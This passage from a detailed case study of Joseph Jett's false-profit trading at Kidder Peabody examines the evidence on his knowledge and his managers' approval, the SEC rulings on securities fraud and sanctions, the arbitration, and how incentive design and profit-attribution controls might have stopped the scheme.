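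Pare's argument helps explain why managers were slow to doubt a trader who seemed to be earning so much. A Kidder employee quoted in The Independent's *Phantom trading scandal will cost GE dollars 350m* made the same point: "nobody wants to ask questions when people are making money". But neither account shows that the managers knew the profits were false. A firm that badly needs profits may ignore a fraud it knows about, or it may be too pleased with the results to look for one.

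### What Jett admitted knowing

Jett never argued in his defence that he had misunderstood Government Trader (GT). He told the SEC judge that by November 1992 he had realised that forward recons "had a time value of money embedded in them", meaning that a later settlement date produced a larger gain. He also admitted that he deliberately pursued these gains, that they shrank each day, and that they appeared in Kidder's books. At oral argument before the commissioners in 2004, he conceded that he had known about the anomaly in GT while he worked at Kidder.

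The judge thought that Jett knew before November 1992 how the gains arose. Forward recons had already produced most of his reported profit that year, and he could hardly have missed their effect on GT's screen. The exact date makes little difference, because about 95 percent of the $338.7 million in illusory profit came after November 1992.

Jett also knew that traders could ask the accounting department to correct a distorted result. He testified that they did so when they lost money, but when they made money "no adjustment was ever requested". The testimony partly supports him, since it suggests that Kidder tolerated errors in a trader's favour and that he was following a common habit. It also shows that he understood a reported profit could be wrong.

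Jett denied that the profits were false, saying they were merely recorded early. The judge found he knew that financing and hedging costs would have used up nearly all of them. She relied partly on his education and his three years of trading before Kidder, and partly on his speech as Man of the Year. In her view, the speech showed that he understood the government bond market well enough to know that nobody made such large profits from strips.

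The judge concluded that Jett had intended to deceive Kidder. She added that if he had not, he was at least reckless, because the size of the profits should have made it obvious that something was wrong. The SEC commissioners found him "at least reckless" and then listed evidence that he had acted deliberately, such as the recons he entered during the balance-sheet reduction with no intention of completing them.

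None of this settles whether Jett deceived anyone. A trader can know that a profit is premature and still act honestly if his managers know it too. The rest of the dispute was about what Jett told Kidder's managers and what they understood.

### Signs that he acted openly

Jett argued that a man committing fraud would have behaved differently. His best evidence was the Red Books, the repo desk's notebooks of upcoming exchanges. They lay open on James Rizzi's desk, and Jett and his staff made entries in them that anyone passing could have read. He seems unlikely to have helped keep such a record if he wanted to conceal the exchanges themselves.

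But the Red Books showed no profit, and Jett needed the repo desk's help to settle his exchanges. The desk had used similar notebooks before he joined the firm, so he could hardly have refused to use them without drawing attention. The notebooks show that he was open about the exchanges, but not that he was open about the profit they produced.

Jett was similarly open with his own traders. When he travelled, Kevin McLaughlin, Jeff Unger and Joe Ossman entered recons for him on his instructions. Any of them could have checked the effect on GT's screen. The judge did not decide how much they understood, and none of them testified.

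Jett also pointed out that he kept his pay in a personal account at Kidder. The firm froze the account on the day it dismissed him. If he had expected the profits to collapse, he might have moved the money out of the firm's reach. This is reasonable evidence that he did not expect to lose his job soon, but weaker evidence that he thought the profits were real. He may have believed he could keep replacing the old gains with new ones, as he had done for more than two years.

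His third example was the 1993 internal audit, when he gave the auditors full access to his desk and traders. He also cited his opposition to individual GT passwords, because the shared password let other traders see the system. But a shared password would also make it harder to prove who had entered a trade, so this example could support either side.

The commissioners rejected these points. They noted that Jett knew GT kept no permanent record of the profit on each exchange, and that no report in general use clearly showed it. He could therefore let others see the exchanges without revealing how they affected his results.

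The commissioners gave more weight to how Jett explained his profits to colleagues, especially his use of the word "arbitrage". Jett replied that it was "general knowledge" that his arbitrage included forward recons. They found that his colleagues had not understood the word that way, and that he had never told them GT recorded a profit automatically.

Jett's Man of the Year speech, in which he credited new customers, fits this pattern. But Cerullo had reviewed the speech beforehand and warned him not to discuss the profitable sales of strips to municipalities. Cerullo therefore approved a misleading explanation to the firm's senior managers, though Cerullo may have believed it.

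### Whether his managers approved

Jett said that Kidder had twice approved his entries. He said that Bernstein and Fiumefreddo agreed during the inquiry of May and June 1993 that he could recognise the profits early, and that from September 1993 his managers ordered him to make forward trades to shrink the balance sheet.

The judge rejected the first claim. She found no false statement by Jett in those meetings, only that he had kept silent about Bernstein's mistake. She also thought it "inconceivable" that Fiumefreddo, an accountant, would have agreed to book growing profits that broke accounting rules and were bound to be discovered.

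Jett testified that Cerullo had attended the meetings too. He said that he and Cerullo had then gone through every exchange in the Red Book for May and June 1993 because of the Federal Reserve's query about Kidder's reports. No other evidence supported this, and the judge found that Cerullo had not known about the Red Books.

Her finding of silence is a little hard to reconcile with her legal conclusions, where she wrote that Jett's dealings with Kidder's staff included "intentional misstatements and omissions". The two are consistent if she meant other conversations, such as the one in which Jett told Barry Finer, the risk manager, about three ordinary sources of profit. She did not say which statements she meant.

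Jett had a stronger case about the balance sheet. Cerullo's plan did call for forward trades. The judge found that Bernstein knew throughout the last quarter of 1993 that exchanges were being cancelled and re-entered for later dates, and that he encouraged the practice, whoever first suggested it. Kidder therefore bore some responsibility for the huge volume of entries that followed.

In January 1996, Jett told the Los Angeles Times that he had found documents proving that "my managers directed my efforts" (*Regulators Ready to File Charges Against Jett*). Lynch answered that no document showed anyone else was aware of the false profits before March 1994. Both men could be right, because managers could order Jett to move strips off the balance sheet without ordering him to book a profit on them. The order also came too late to explain the roughly $145 million of illusory profit already on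 the books.

Jett also argued that his managers had a motive. Cerullo received bonuses of $11.4 million for 1992 and $15.4 million for 1993, and his pay depended largely on the division's performance. Part of Mullin's 1992 bonus reflected Jett's results. In early 1994, Kidder was negotiating its line of credit with the Union Bank of Switzerland. Jett argued that Kidder used him until it got the financing, then changed its view of the accounting and blamed him for the loss.

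The timing gives this theory some support, since Kidder obtained its financing around the end of March 1994, at about the same time that Cerullo ordered Jett to clear the exchanges. But Cerullo had asked Bernstein to investigate several weeks earlier, while the financing was still uncertain. If Cerullo had known the profits were false and needed them to impress a bank, he would have had good reason to wait.

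Bond-trading executives at other firms also doubted that the scheme could have escaped Kidder's finance staff and auditors, according to The Independent. But the judge and the commissioners thought it even less likely that managers had knowingly let the false profits grow to hundreds of millions of dollars, because the profits would eventually have to come off the books and the managers would suffer for it.

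This argument is weaker than it looks, because Jett faced the same prospect and, according to the judge's own findings, carried on. Managers with large annual bonuses might have taken the same risk.

The managers' behaviour is more persuasive. If Cerullo had approved the method, he would not have needed to keep asking where the profits came from. Bernstein's 1993 memo and Kidder's large investigation in March 1994 also make more sense if the managers did not understand the recons than if they had approved them.

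Jett also attributed a larger role to Cerullo over time. In meetings in April 1994, he told Kidder's managers only that he had "presumed" Cerullo knew his approach. By August, according to an unnamed source in the Roanoke Times, he had told federal prosecutors that Cerullo devised the scheme and ordered him to carry it out. The source may have exaggerated Jett's claims, but at the SEC hearing Jett still gave Cerullo a much larger role than he had in April. He also described the trading strategy there as one he had carefully planned himself.

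### The diary and the missing witnesses

Jett offered a computerised diary to support his account. He kept a longer version on his personal computer and uploaded a shorter one to Kidder's system for his secretary. He said the shorter version left out only personal information, personnel matters and scandalous material.

The judge compared the two versions and found that many entries supporting Jett's case appeared only in the one on his personal computer. These entries were about ordinary business, so by Jett's own description they should have been in both. Jett had kept the computer for a few weeks after Kidder dismissed him, which gave him an opportunity to add them. The commissioners noted that some entries had no date and others had dates that were obviously wrong.

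The judge said that the differences suggested "additional spin", whether Jett wrote the diary entries at the time or later. She gave the entries no weight where they supported his version of a disputed event, and the commissioners agreed. Neither decision found that Jett had forged the diary, but the decisions left him without a reliable written record of any manager approving the profits.

He also complained that the SEC's enforcement staff had not called six Kidder employees who might have helped him. They were Fiumefreddo, the programmer Mike Benatar, the assistant controller Robert Chersi, and the three traders who had entered exchanges for Jett. He asked the judge to infer that their evidence would have damaged the SEC's case. Jett said Kidder had caused its employees to refuse to speak to his lawyers.

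The judge declined to draw that inference against either side. Jett could have subpoenaed the six, and he already had transcripts or notes of what they had told the investigators. He may not have called them because he expected little help from them, but lawyers often avoid calling hostile witnesses. Fiumefreddo and Benatar had taken part in the 1993 conversations, so without their testimony the judge had to choose mainly between Jett's and Bernstein's accounts of what was said.

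Jett told the commissioners that federal prosecutors and an arbitration panel had cleared him. The prosecutors interviewed him and did not bring charges, and in January 1998 the panel rejected Kidder's claim for money from him. Black Enterprise also described the arbitration as a victory for Jett. But prosecutors need stronger proof than the SEC does, and they may drop a case without believing the suspect. The arbitrators split two to one, the third wanted to award Kidder $60 million, and all three refused to give Jett his deferred bonuses. The panel issued no formal findings, so its award does not show whether the majority believed that Kidder had approved the profits.

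### Race and the claim of scapegoating

Jett is Black, and the press raised his race within days of his dismissal. *Wall Street 'dictator' held sway in false trades scandal* (Black, 1994) reported that colleagues saw him as domineering and as someone who routinely threatened people, and suggested that his race might complicate the case. According to Black Enterprise, Jett later accused Kidder and GE of racism and said they had made him a scapegoat for a firm already in trouble.

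After the commissioners' decision in 2004, Jett mocked the idea that his managers had failed to understand his trading, telling Black Enterprise that this was one of the few times in American history when "white men stand up and say a black man is too smart for them". He had a fair point that the managers' defence sounded odd, but the commissioners had found only that Mullin and Cerullo did not look closely at the recons, not that they were incapable of understanding them.

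The judge at the SEC hearing wrote that Jett alluded "obliquely" to poor race relations at Kidder but made no specific allegation. She searched the evidence anyway, because of reports that Wall Street lacked diversity. She found no discriminatory treatment that would bear on whether Kidder knew about the recons or approved them. Her finding did not cover every aspect of how Kidder treated him.

On appeal, Jett represented himself and directly accused Kidder, the enforcement staff, the Commission and the judge of discriminating against him. The commissioners said such discrimination would be "repugnant and intolerable" but that he had not shown it had happened. They called his claims vague and unsubstantiated, and said he was treating disagreement with his evidence as a sign of prejudice.

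The claim that Jett was a scapegoat is better supported if it means that Kidder wanted one person to take the blame. Dennis Dammerman, the GE executive who replaced Carpenter, said on the day Lynch's findings appeared that the scheme was "the work of one employee, acting alone". Jett did not bear all the consequences, since three of the executives above him lost their jobs, but he was the only one Kidder accused of dishonesty.

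Jett also said that Kidder paid other employees' legal fees but not his. However, the arbitration award ordered the release of the money in his account after Kidder had recovered "attorneys' fees advanced", which suggests that the firm had paid some of his legal fees at one stage.

### The sale of Kidder

GE sold most of Kidder to PaineWebber within months of the Lynch report. The Independent's *Kidder goes to Wall Street rival in deal worth dollars 670m* reported that GE would receive the equivalent of a 22 percent stake in PaineWebber in exchange for Kidder's main businesses and about $580 million of marketable securities. The businesses themselves therefore brought in less than $90 million. GE had spent $1.17 billion buying Kidder and bailing it out.

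The false profits contributed to the sale, as the Los Angeles Times noted, but GE had other reasons to leave the business. Carpenter had already tried to sell Kidder to the financial company Primerica in 1992, before most of Jett's false profits appeared. In 1994, rising interest rates hurt the market for mortgage-backed securities, on which Kidder depended heavily, and the firm lost more than $25 million in the second quarter.

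Welch called the $210 million charge "a peanut" compared with GE's annual earnings of more than $4 billion. GE kept all the liabilities connected with the affair, so PaineWebber did not take on the legal risk from Jett's trading.

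## Why did the SEC's judge and its commissioners disagree about fraud?

The SEC judge and the commissioners agreed that Jett had deceived Kidder. But US securities fraud law covers a deception only if it is connected with buying or selling securities. In 1998 the judge found no such connection, because an exchange with the Federal Reserve is neither a purchase nor a sale. In 2004 the commissioners found four connections, relying partly on a 2002 Supreme Court decision. Their ruling added securities fraud to the findings against Jett but hardly changed his punishment.

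### The charges

The SEC brought two kinds of charge in January 1996. One was securities fraud, under both the Securities Act of 1933, which forbids fraud "in the offer or sale" of securities, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which forbids it "in connection with the purchase or sale" of a security. The enforcement staff had to show that Jett deliberately or recklessly deceived Kidder about something important, and that the deception was connected to securities transactions in the way the statutes required.

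The other charge was that Jett caused and helped Kidder to keep false books and records. Securities firms must keep accurate ledgers and file accurate reports with their regulators, and a firm breaks these rules if its records are wrong, even if nobody meant to deceive. To prove that Jett had helped, the staff also had to show that he knew his part was improper, but they did not have to show any connection with a purchase or sale.

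The staff needed to prove only that each charge was more likely true than not. Jett argued for a stricter standard, but the judge and the commissioners rejected it, citing a 1981 Supreme Court decision.

### Why the judge found no securities fraud

The SEC judge found that Jett had intended to deceive Kidder. The judge also found the deception material, because any reasonable investor would care about a $300 million error in a securities firm's accounts.

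The SEC's judge concluded that the exchanges were "economic nullities", in which Kidder neither bought nor sold anything. Jett cancelled almost all of those entered after September 1993, so they existed only in Kidder's records.

The enforcement staff argued that the recons were still "directly related" to Jett's real trading, because they covered up his losses and kept him in his job. The judge thought this link was too weak, because the false profits were much larger than the losses and Jett could have kept creating false profits even if he had stopped real trading. In her view, the only connection was that Kidder had hired him to trade securities, which put him in a position to commit the fraud.

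The judge relied heavily on *Chemical Bank v. Arthur Andersen*, a 1984 decision by the federal appeals court in New York. In that case, a borrower had pledged stock as security for a loan, and someone had misrepresented the borrower's finances but not the stock. The court held that this was not securities fraud, because the law was meant to protect people who are deceived in securities transactions. Nobody who bought bonds from Jett or sold them to him had been deceived about those trades.

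A securities firm can be the victim of securities fraud, as in *United States v. Naftalin*, a 1979 Supreme Court case in which a customer ordered brokers to sell shares and failed to deliver them when the price moved against him. But the SEC's judge found no case that applied the law to an employee merely for defrauding the securities firm he worked for. By her reasoning, Jett resembled a salesman who falsifies his sales figures to win a bonus.

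The judge did hold Jett responsible for false books and records, because Kidder's ledgers and FOCUS reports included the false profits. She dismissed the same charge over the daily journal of trades and the trade tickets, which accurately recorded what Jett had entered. The SEC never charged Kidder itself.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 2002

Jett and the enforcement staff finished their written arguments on appeal in November 1998, but the commissioners did not hear oral argument until February 2004. In the meantime, the Supreme Court decided the case of Charles Zandford, a Maryland stockbroker. An elderly man had entrusted him with $419,255 to invest for himself and his disabled daughter. The SEC alleged that Zandford had sold about $343,000 of their securities and kept the money.

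An appeals court had ordered the dismissal of the SEC's case against Charles Zandford, reasoning that his sales were routine and that the fraud lay in stealing the proceeds afterwards. Justice Stevens (2002), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Charles Zandford*, reversed that decision for a unanimous court. He wrote that the sales and the fraud "were not independent events", because Zandford had made each sale to further his scheme. ElderLawAnswers' summary, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Zandford*, notes that the court found the law's wording ambiguous and deferred to the SEC's broad reading.

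Stevens also said that a broker does not commit securities fraud by embezzling cash from a client's account or by exploiting a client's trust to draw him into a fraudulent property deal.

The commissioners concluded that *Zandford* overruled any suggestion in *Chemical Bank* that the deception must concern the securities themselves. This removed much of the legal support for the judge's view of Jett's real trading. She had noted in 1998 that the Supreme Court had mostly moved away from broad readings of the law, but the Court read it broadly in *Zandford*.

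But *Zandford* did not undermine the judge's finding that an exchange is not a sale. Zandford used real sales to steal, while Jett deceived Kidder with exchanges, so the commissioners still had to find purchases or sales connected to his fraud.

### The Commission's four grounds

This was awkward for the SEC commissioners because they had also found that the exchanges produced no real profit. They connected the fraud with real trades around the exchanges and with trades that Kidder wrongly believed had taken place, without trying to show that an exchange was itself a trade.

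Kidder sometimes had to buy strips to carry out a recon, so the entry that created a false profit could also lead to a real purchase. The commissioners accepted that this did not happen if Kidder already owned the strips, borrowed them or cancelled the recon. This exception is large, because more than half of the false profit came from the months when Jett cancelled nearly every recon. The false profit also did not cause the purchases, since the repo desk needed the strips to complete a recon whatever profit Kidder's computer showed.

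Because of the false profits, Kidder raised Jett's capital limits, which let him make larger real trades. The commissioners cited an earlier case in which a customer bought securities on the advice of a trainee posing as an experienced stockbroker. They saw Kidder as a similar victim, misled about the person trading with its money.

This ground is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether any exchange was real. A false record can lead a firm to finance genuine trades, and Jett's genuine trading and interest lost $74.7 million. But the argument could also cover a trader who lied about his degree to get hired, since he too would have misled his employer into trading through him, and it is not obvious that Congress meant to treat every such lie as securities fraud.

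The judge found that the scheme "existed independently from real trading", but the commissioners called the two "inextricably tied". Kidder based Jett's pay on his trading results, and he used the recons to make poor results look better. The commissioners compared him to a broker who loses a client's money and then sends out false account statements.

The judge and the commissioners disagreed about the facts as well as the law, since independent events would also fail the *Zandford* test. The commissioners had some support from the auditors' finding that illusory profits tended to be larger when real results were worse. But the desk's real results were positive for the first ten months of 1992 and the first half of 1993, so for much of the scheme Jett was exaggerating a modest profit rather than hiding an overall loss.

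The commissioners held that Jett would have committed securities fraud even if he had made no real trades, because Kidder believed that its profits came from trading. Courts had already found securities fraud in cases where people sold securities that did not exist. By this reasoning, the fact that the exchanges were not real helped the SEC's case, because it made Jett's account of his profits false. The comparison is imperfect because the victims in those cases thought they were acquiring a security, whereas Kidder thought it was rewarding a successful trader.

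The commissioners could therefore consistently call the exchanges unreal and still find securities fraud. Their argument about capital limits connects the fraud most convincingly with real trades, and their argument about pretended trades deals most directly with the judge's objection. The purchases of strips add less support because they explain only some of the exchanges.

The commissioners also argued that fraud against a securities firm can harm the public by raising the fees that investors pay, misleading customers about the firm's finances or even making the firm collapse. None of this happened to Kidder's customers, and neither decision found any harm to them or to the firms that traded with Jett.

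### The sanctions

| | Judge, 1998 | Commission, 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securities fraud | Not proved | Proved |
| False books and records | Proved | Proved |
| Bar from the securities industry | Yes | Yes |
| Repayment of bonuses | $8.21 million plus interest | $8.21 million without interest |
| Civil penalty | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Jett owed less after the commissioners found him liable for fraud than he had under the judge's order, because they did not charge him interest. The judge had ordered interest from January 1993 on the first bonus and from January 1994 on the second. At an illustrative 7 percent a year, compounded quarterly, the interest would have come to about $8.6 million by March 2004, more than the bonuses. The commissioners said that interest was normally due but used their discretion not to order it "under the circumstances of this case".

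The enforcement staff had asked for $11.4 million in repayment and another $11.4 million in penalties. The judge set the repayment at $8.21 million because Kidder had never paid the rest of the bonuses. She acknowledged that Kidder's slow response had increased the 1993 bonus, but she did not lower the repayment to reflect this, since the firm had not knowingly encouraged the scheme.

The law allowed a penalty of up to $100,000 for "each act or omission" without defining the term. A thousand recons counted separately would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million, while the whole scheme counted as one act would have allowed at most $100,000. The judge counted two courses of action, one for the recons up to the end of 1992 and one for those of 1993 and 1994, and set the penalty at $200,000. The commissioners kept that amount.

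The commissioners barred Jett from the industry partly because he showed no remorse and wanted to trade government securities again. They also considered that he had no earlier violations and that neither Kidder nor its computer system still existed. The judge had also barred him, despite believing his promise not to enter forward recons again.

Jett's two main supervisors settled with the SEC in 1996 over their failure to supervise him reasonably. Cerullo accepted a $50,000 penalty and a 12-month suspension from supervisory work. The $50,000 was less than 0.2 percent of the $26.8 million in bonuses Kidder had awarded him for 1992 and 1993. Mullin accepted a $25,000 penalty, three months out of the industry and another three months without supervisory duties. The SEC issued the order against Mullin on 20 May 1996, the day Jett's hearing began.

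### Why prosecutors and arbitrators reached different results

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan were still investigating Jett in January 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civil Charges Against Ex-trader* (1996). They never charged him, but a conviction would have required proof beyond reasonable doubt, so the same evidence could have been enough for the SEC but too weak for a criminal trial.

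The dispute over purchases and sales probably does not explain the prosecutors' decision, because they can charge wire fraud, which requires a scheme to defraud and the use of interstate communications but no connection with securities. Zandford went to prison for wire fraud before the SEC's case against him reached the Supreme Court.

Kidder froze Jett's accounts when it dismissed him, and he went to court to recover $4.8 million in cash and $130,000 in vested pay, the Los Angeles Times' *Fired Trader Seeks Release of Funds* reported. Kidder in turn claimed money from Jett. An arbitration panel of the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body that regulated securities firms, heard both sides' claims.

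Some accounts date the result to 1996 and others to 1998 because the panel ruled in stages. *Joseph Jett v. Kidder Peabody & Co. Incorporated*, a New York court's opinion on FindLaw, gives the dates of the earlier stages.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 December 1996 | The panel issues an interim award after 18 days of hearings |
| January to March 1997 | It holds three more hearings, on legal fees and the frozen account |
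| 16 December 1997 | The court orders it to decide the remaining issues within 30 days |
| 28 January 1998 | The panel issues its final award |

By December 1997, Kidder's only open claim was for $950,000 in legal fees it had advanced to Jett, so the panel had already settled its main claims in the 1996 award. Yet $2.7 million of Jett's money remained frozen. The final award confirmed, by two votes to one, that Jett owed Kidder no damages. It also released the balance of his account after repayment of the advanced fees.

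The arbitrators had to decide whether Jett owed Kidder money, while the SEC had to decide whether he had broken securities law. A firm can lose a claim against a dishonest employee for other reasons, such as its own carelessness. The SEC was not a party to the arbitration, so the award did not bind it. The SEC ordered Jett to pay it the $8.21 million to deprive him of what he had gained, not to compensate Kidder.

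The two cases also rested on different evidence. Jett told the commissioners that he had explained his strategy better to the arbitrators and had held back its "more technical aspects" from the judge, who he felt "lacked the mental firepower" to follow them. The commissioners replied that he'd had every opportunity to present his case to her.

The award still has some value as evidence. Two arbitrators heard weeks of testimony and were not persuaded that Jett should pay Kidder anything, which suggests they saw serious weaknesses in the firm's case. But the panel also denied Jett roughly $3 million in deferred bonuses, which would be odd if it thought he had earned them honestly.

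### The court order of 2007

Jett had 60 days to challenge the commissioners' decision in a federal appeals court, but he did not. In 2006 the SEC asked a federal district court in New York to enforce the decision, and Jett tried to reopen the case there. He said the SEC had never told him about the ruling. He said it had written to a mailbox shop that had closed in 2001 and faxed a number at a FedEx branch that he had meant to use for only one day.

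Judge Kaplan (2007), in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jett*, rejected this argument because Jett had supplied the address and fax number himself and never updated them. Kaplan also doubted that Jett had been unaware of the decision. On 2 May 2004, when Jett still had two days left to appeal, the New York Times had quoted him dismissing his bar from Wall Street with "Who cares?"

Kaplan ordered Jett to comply with the decision, including the $8.21 million repayment and the $200,000 penalty. But only an appeals court could review the decision itself, and no court has ruled on whether the commissioners were right to treat Jett's deception of his employer as securities fraud.

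## Would better measurement or weaker bonuses have prevented it?

Weaker bonuses would probably not have stopped Jett. He could enter a forward recon in seconds, so even a small share of the recorded profit made it worthwhile, and he also needed the profit to keep his job. Better measurement could have exposed him early. By the end of October 1992, a report that separated profit on Federal Reserve exchanges from profit on real trades would have shown about $17 million on the exchanges, where the correct figure was practically zero. Kidder awarded his first large bonus two months later.

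### What Kidder paid for

The bonus figures below come from the SEC judge, and the real results come from the SEC commissioners.

| | 1992 | 1993 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported profit | $32.5 million | $150.7 million |
| Real trading and interest | −$7.9 million | −$47.5 million |
| Jett's bonus | $2.1 million | $9.3 million |
| Bonus as a share of reported profit | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| Part paid, including withheld tax | $1.54 million | $6.67 million |
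| Part deferred | $0.56 million | $2.63 million |
| Cerullo's bonus | $11.4 million | $15.4 million |

Neither decision describes a formula for Jett's bonus, but the similar percentages suggest that reported profit largely determined it. His bonus for 1991 was only 0.6 percent of profit. He made no real profit in 1992 or 1993, so a bonus based on a percentage of it would have been zero in both years.

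Mullin and Cerullo also gained, because their bonuses partly reflected Jett's results. Jett's desk supplied about 27 percent of the 1993 profit of Cerullo's division. Falkenstein put Cerullo's bonus that year at $20 million and attributed it mainly to overseeing Jett, but the SEC's figure is lower, and most of the division's profit came from other desks. Even so, Kidder gave the two men best placed to question Jett's profits a reason to hope those profits were real.

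### The economics of a flawed measure

Economists call an employer a principal and the person it pays an agent. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied an agent who divides his effort among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The bonus may make her work harder, but it may also lead her to neglect her students' curiosity, creative thinking and anything else the test doesn't measure.

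In their model, pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus rate multiplied by measured performance. The agent adds effort to a task until the extra bonus no longer covers the extra cost to him. With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus rate is proportional to:

**value of effort on the measured task − (value of effort on the unmeasured task × effort drawn away from it)**

"Effort drawn away" is the amount of unmeasured work the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If that loss is large enough, the best rate is zero or even negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured work is essential and the agent can switch freely between tasks. This holds even if he doesn't mind risk.

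A recon entry had no value to Kidder, so the formula gives no reason to reward it. But Kidder could not set a separate bonus rate for recons, because its ledger added their gains to the results of real trading. The model allows for a single measure that reflects several activities, including some the principal does not want, and Holmstrom and Milgrom give manipulating accounting figures as an example.

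Neglect of other work explains less here than in the case of the teacher. If the $664 billion of exchanges entered at Kidder in March 1994 averaged $200 million each, there were about 3,300 of them. At 12 seconds each, they would have taken about 11 hours that month, leaving Jett plenty of time for real trading.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) addressed a closer problem, in which the measure that determines pay differs from what the principal wants. Baker showed that such a measure generally gives the agent the wrong incentives, even if he is indifferent to risk. How strongly the principal should reward the measure depends on how closely the agent's actions move it and the true objective together. Profitable trades raised both Kidder's measure and its wealth, while recons raised only the measure.

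A small illustrative model shows how much this matters. Suppose a trader can spend effort on real trading or on false entries, and each becomes harder the more of it he does, with the cost rising as the square of the effort. Let *g* be the profit recorded by an hour of false entries, divided by the profit from an hour of real trading. The bonus rate that leaves the firm and the trader best off together is:

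**best bonus rate = 1 ÷ (1 + g²)**

If false entries are impossible, *g* is zero and the trader should keep all of each extra dollar, with the firm taking its share by lowering his fixed pay. If an hour of making false entries adds as much recorded profit as an hour of real trading, the best bonus rate falls to 50 percent. If it adds ten times as much, the best rate falls to 1 percent.

Jett's original target of $1 million a month is roughly $6,000 an hour. A trader entering a recon every 12 seconds, each with a first-day gain of $1.97 million, would record about $590 million an hour. The ratio of these amounts puts *g* near 100,000. At that value the best bonus rate is practically zero, and the firm would do better to fix the measure than to adjust the bonus.

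### Smaller bonuses, later bonuses and repayment

In the earlier example, a $100 million recon entered on 1 December for settlement on 1 March leaves about $1.3 million of gain on the books at the end of the year. At Jett's 1993 rate of 6.2 percent, that one entry would add about $81,000 to his bonus. To reduce that amount to less than $10, Kidder would have had to cut the rate to less than a thousandth of a percent. At that rate, a trader who made a real profit of $10 million would earn a bonus of about $76.

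Fear of dismissal or a dislike of deceiving people may deter a trader from cheating, as may the effort it takes, so a smaller bonus might keep an undecided trader honest. But when Jett began entering forward recons, his bonus for the year was only $5,000, and the SEC commissioners found that his job was in jeopardy. A fixed salary would not have removed that pressure as long as Kidder judged him on the same ledger.

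Managers can also use judgement to correct a flawed measure. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) found that objective and subjective measures can reinforce each other, and that a more accurate objective measure sometimes makes it worth relying more on judgement. Kidder would have used some judgement by discounting the interest on Jett's holdings, but the gains from recons appeared as trading profit, so a manager could discount them only if he knew their source.

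Kidder deferred about 28 percent of Jett's two large bonuses. If it had deferred 60 percent for three years, he would have received about $4.6 million before his dismissal instead of $8.21 million. He was dismissed 16 months after the first large bonus, so he would have received neither bonus by then if Kidder had deferred both in full for two years.

Deferring bonuses would not have revealed the false profits, though, and it might have given Jett another reason to keep generating them until the payment date. Deferral would have worked better if Kidder had checked whether the profit behind each bonus lasted. No recon ran for more than 203 days, so all those open at the end of 1992 had to settle by late July 1993. By August, Kidder could have traced those positions and found that their gains had disappeared. It could not have seen this from the ledger's total, because newer recons had more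 than replaced the lost gains.

Kidder tried to recover money from Jett through arbitration and failed. If his contract had required him to return any bonus based on profits the firm later corrected, Kidder might not have had to prove that he had deceived it. But it could have recovered at most the $8.21 million it had paid him, of which he received about $5.5 million after tax, and its pre-tax charge was $350 million.

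The threat of repayment deters a trader only if he expects someone to discover the problem. Falkenstein similarly argued that legal consequences are too remote to influence behaviour. The threat of repayment may work better on supervisors, who can reduce their own risk by checking. If Cerullo had known in 1993 that Kidder would later cut his severance because of Jett's results, he would have had a financial reason to ask harder questions.

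### Restricting the entries

Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that when an employer cannot measure an employee's performance well, it can restrict what the employee does instead of changing his pay. GT's five-day limit on settlement dates worked as such a restriction until November 1992. The limit made the false profit much harder to accumulate, though it did not prevent the scheme.

To keep the full $338.7 million on the books with equal daily recons at Jett's average coupon of 10.25 percent, a trader would have to enter about $43 billion a day if the maximum were seven calendar days. If the maximum were two days, about as long as the repo desk generally needed to find the strips, he would have to enter about $400 billion a day. By comparison, all the exchanges entered at Kidder in March 1994 averaged $21 billion a day.

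Kidder could also have stopped its traders from recording exchanges with the Federal Reserve themselves. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another. The repo desk already arranged the exchanges, so it could have recorded each one on the day it took place. The traders could still have done real arbitrage, because its profit comes from buying and selling.

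### Splitting each day's profit

Banks now commonly break a desk's daily profit into its causes, a practice called profit attribution. A simple version separates the gain on new trades, the effect of time passing on older positions, and the effect of changes in market prices. In the earlier example of a trader who enters $100 million of 90-day recons every day, the total profit for day 30 is about $1.3 million, which looks healthy. The breakdown would show that all the profit comes from new entries and that the trader loses money on them afterwards, whereas a dealer holding strips would normally expect them to gain value as time passes.

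A dealer who buys from one customer and sells to another at a higher price makes money at once, so a gain on new trades is not suspicious in itself. Kidder would have had to compare the gain with the amount of customer business. In the second half of 1993, Jett told Barry Finer that customers, arbitrage and trades between related securities each supplied about a third of his profit. The ledger showed $84 million in profit for those six months, so by Jett's account customer trades should have earned about $28 million. With a breakdown, Finer could have checked that figure instead of passing on Jett's answer.

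Adding up the profits on exchanges separately would have been a more decisive test. An exchange with the Federal Reserve cannot earn a profit, so managers would have known in advance that the total should be close to zero. They would have needed to allow for about one day's interest on next-day exchanges, or $22,000 on $100 million of an 8 percent bond, but not for a total that grew every month.

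Kidder already had the labels it needed to separate the exchanges from real trades. According to the SEC judge, GT automatically assigned recons to one internal account and stripping instructions to another. But the firm's Profit and Position Report grouped profit by security, which mixed the exchanges with real trades in the same bonds and strips.

This test would have caught an entry because it had no counterparty. It would also have helped Bernstein in June 1993, when he wrongly concluded that forward recons had no effect on profit. He could have seen his mistake from a line showing $58.5 million of profit from exchanges since January, without having to understand GT's prices.

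Someone other than the trader would have had to produce the report. Mullin vaguely remembered telling traders to inform the accountants about forward transactions, but could not say who had been present. Bernstein wavered over whether the trader or the accounting group was responsible for pointing out such entries. The judge observed that it was against a trader's interest to ask for a correction that reduced his reported profit.

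### Counting the strips and waiting for settlement

As a second test, Kidder could have compared Jett's open recons with the number of strips in existence. By the end of July 1993, his open recons for one bond already required every available principal strip. A warning at that point would have come after his first large bonus, but before his $9.3 million bonus and most of the illusory profit.

This test does not need a counterparty either, since it checks only whether delivery is possible. But a trader can stay below the limit by spreading false recons over more bonds. The firm would also have to count recons separately from stripping instructions, because subtracting one from the other could make an impossible position look small. A lower threshold would help, since a dealer who planned to deliver even a fifth of all the principal strips of one bond should be able to say where he would get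 them.

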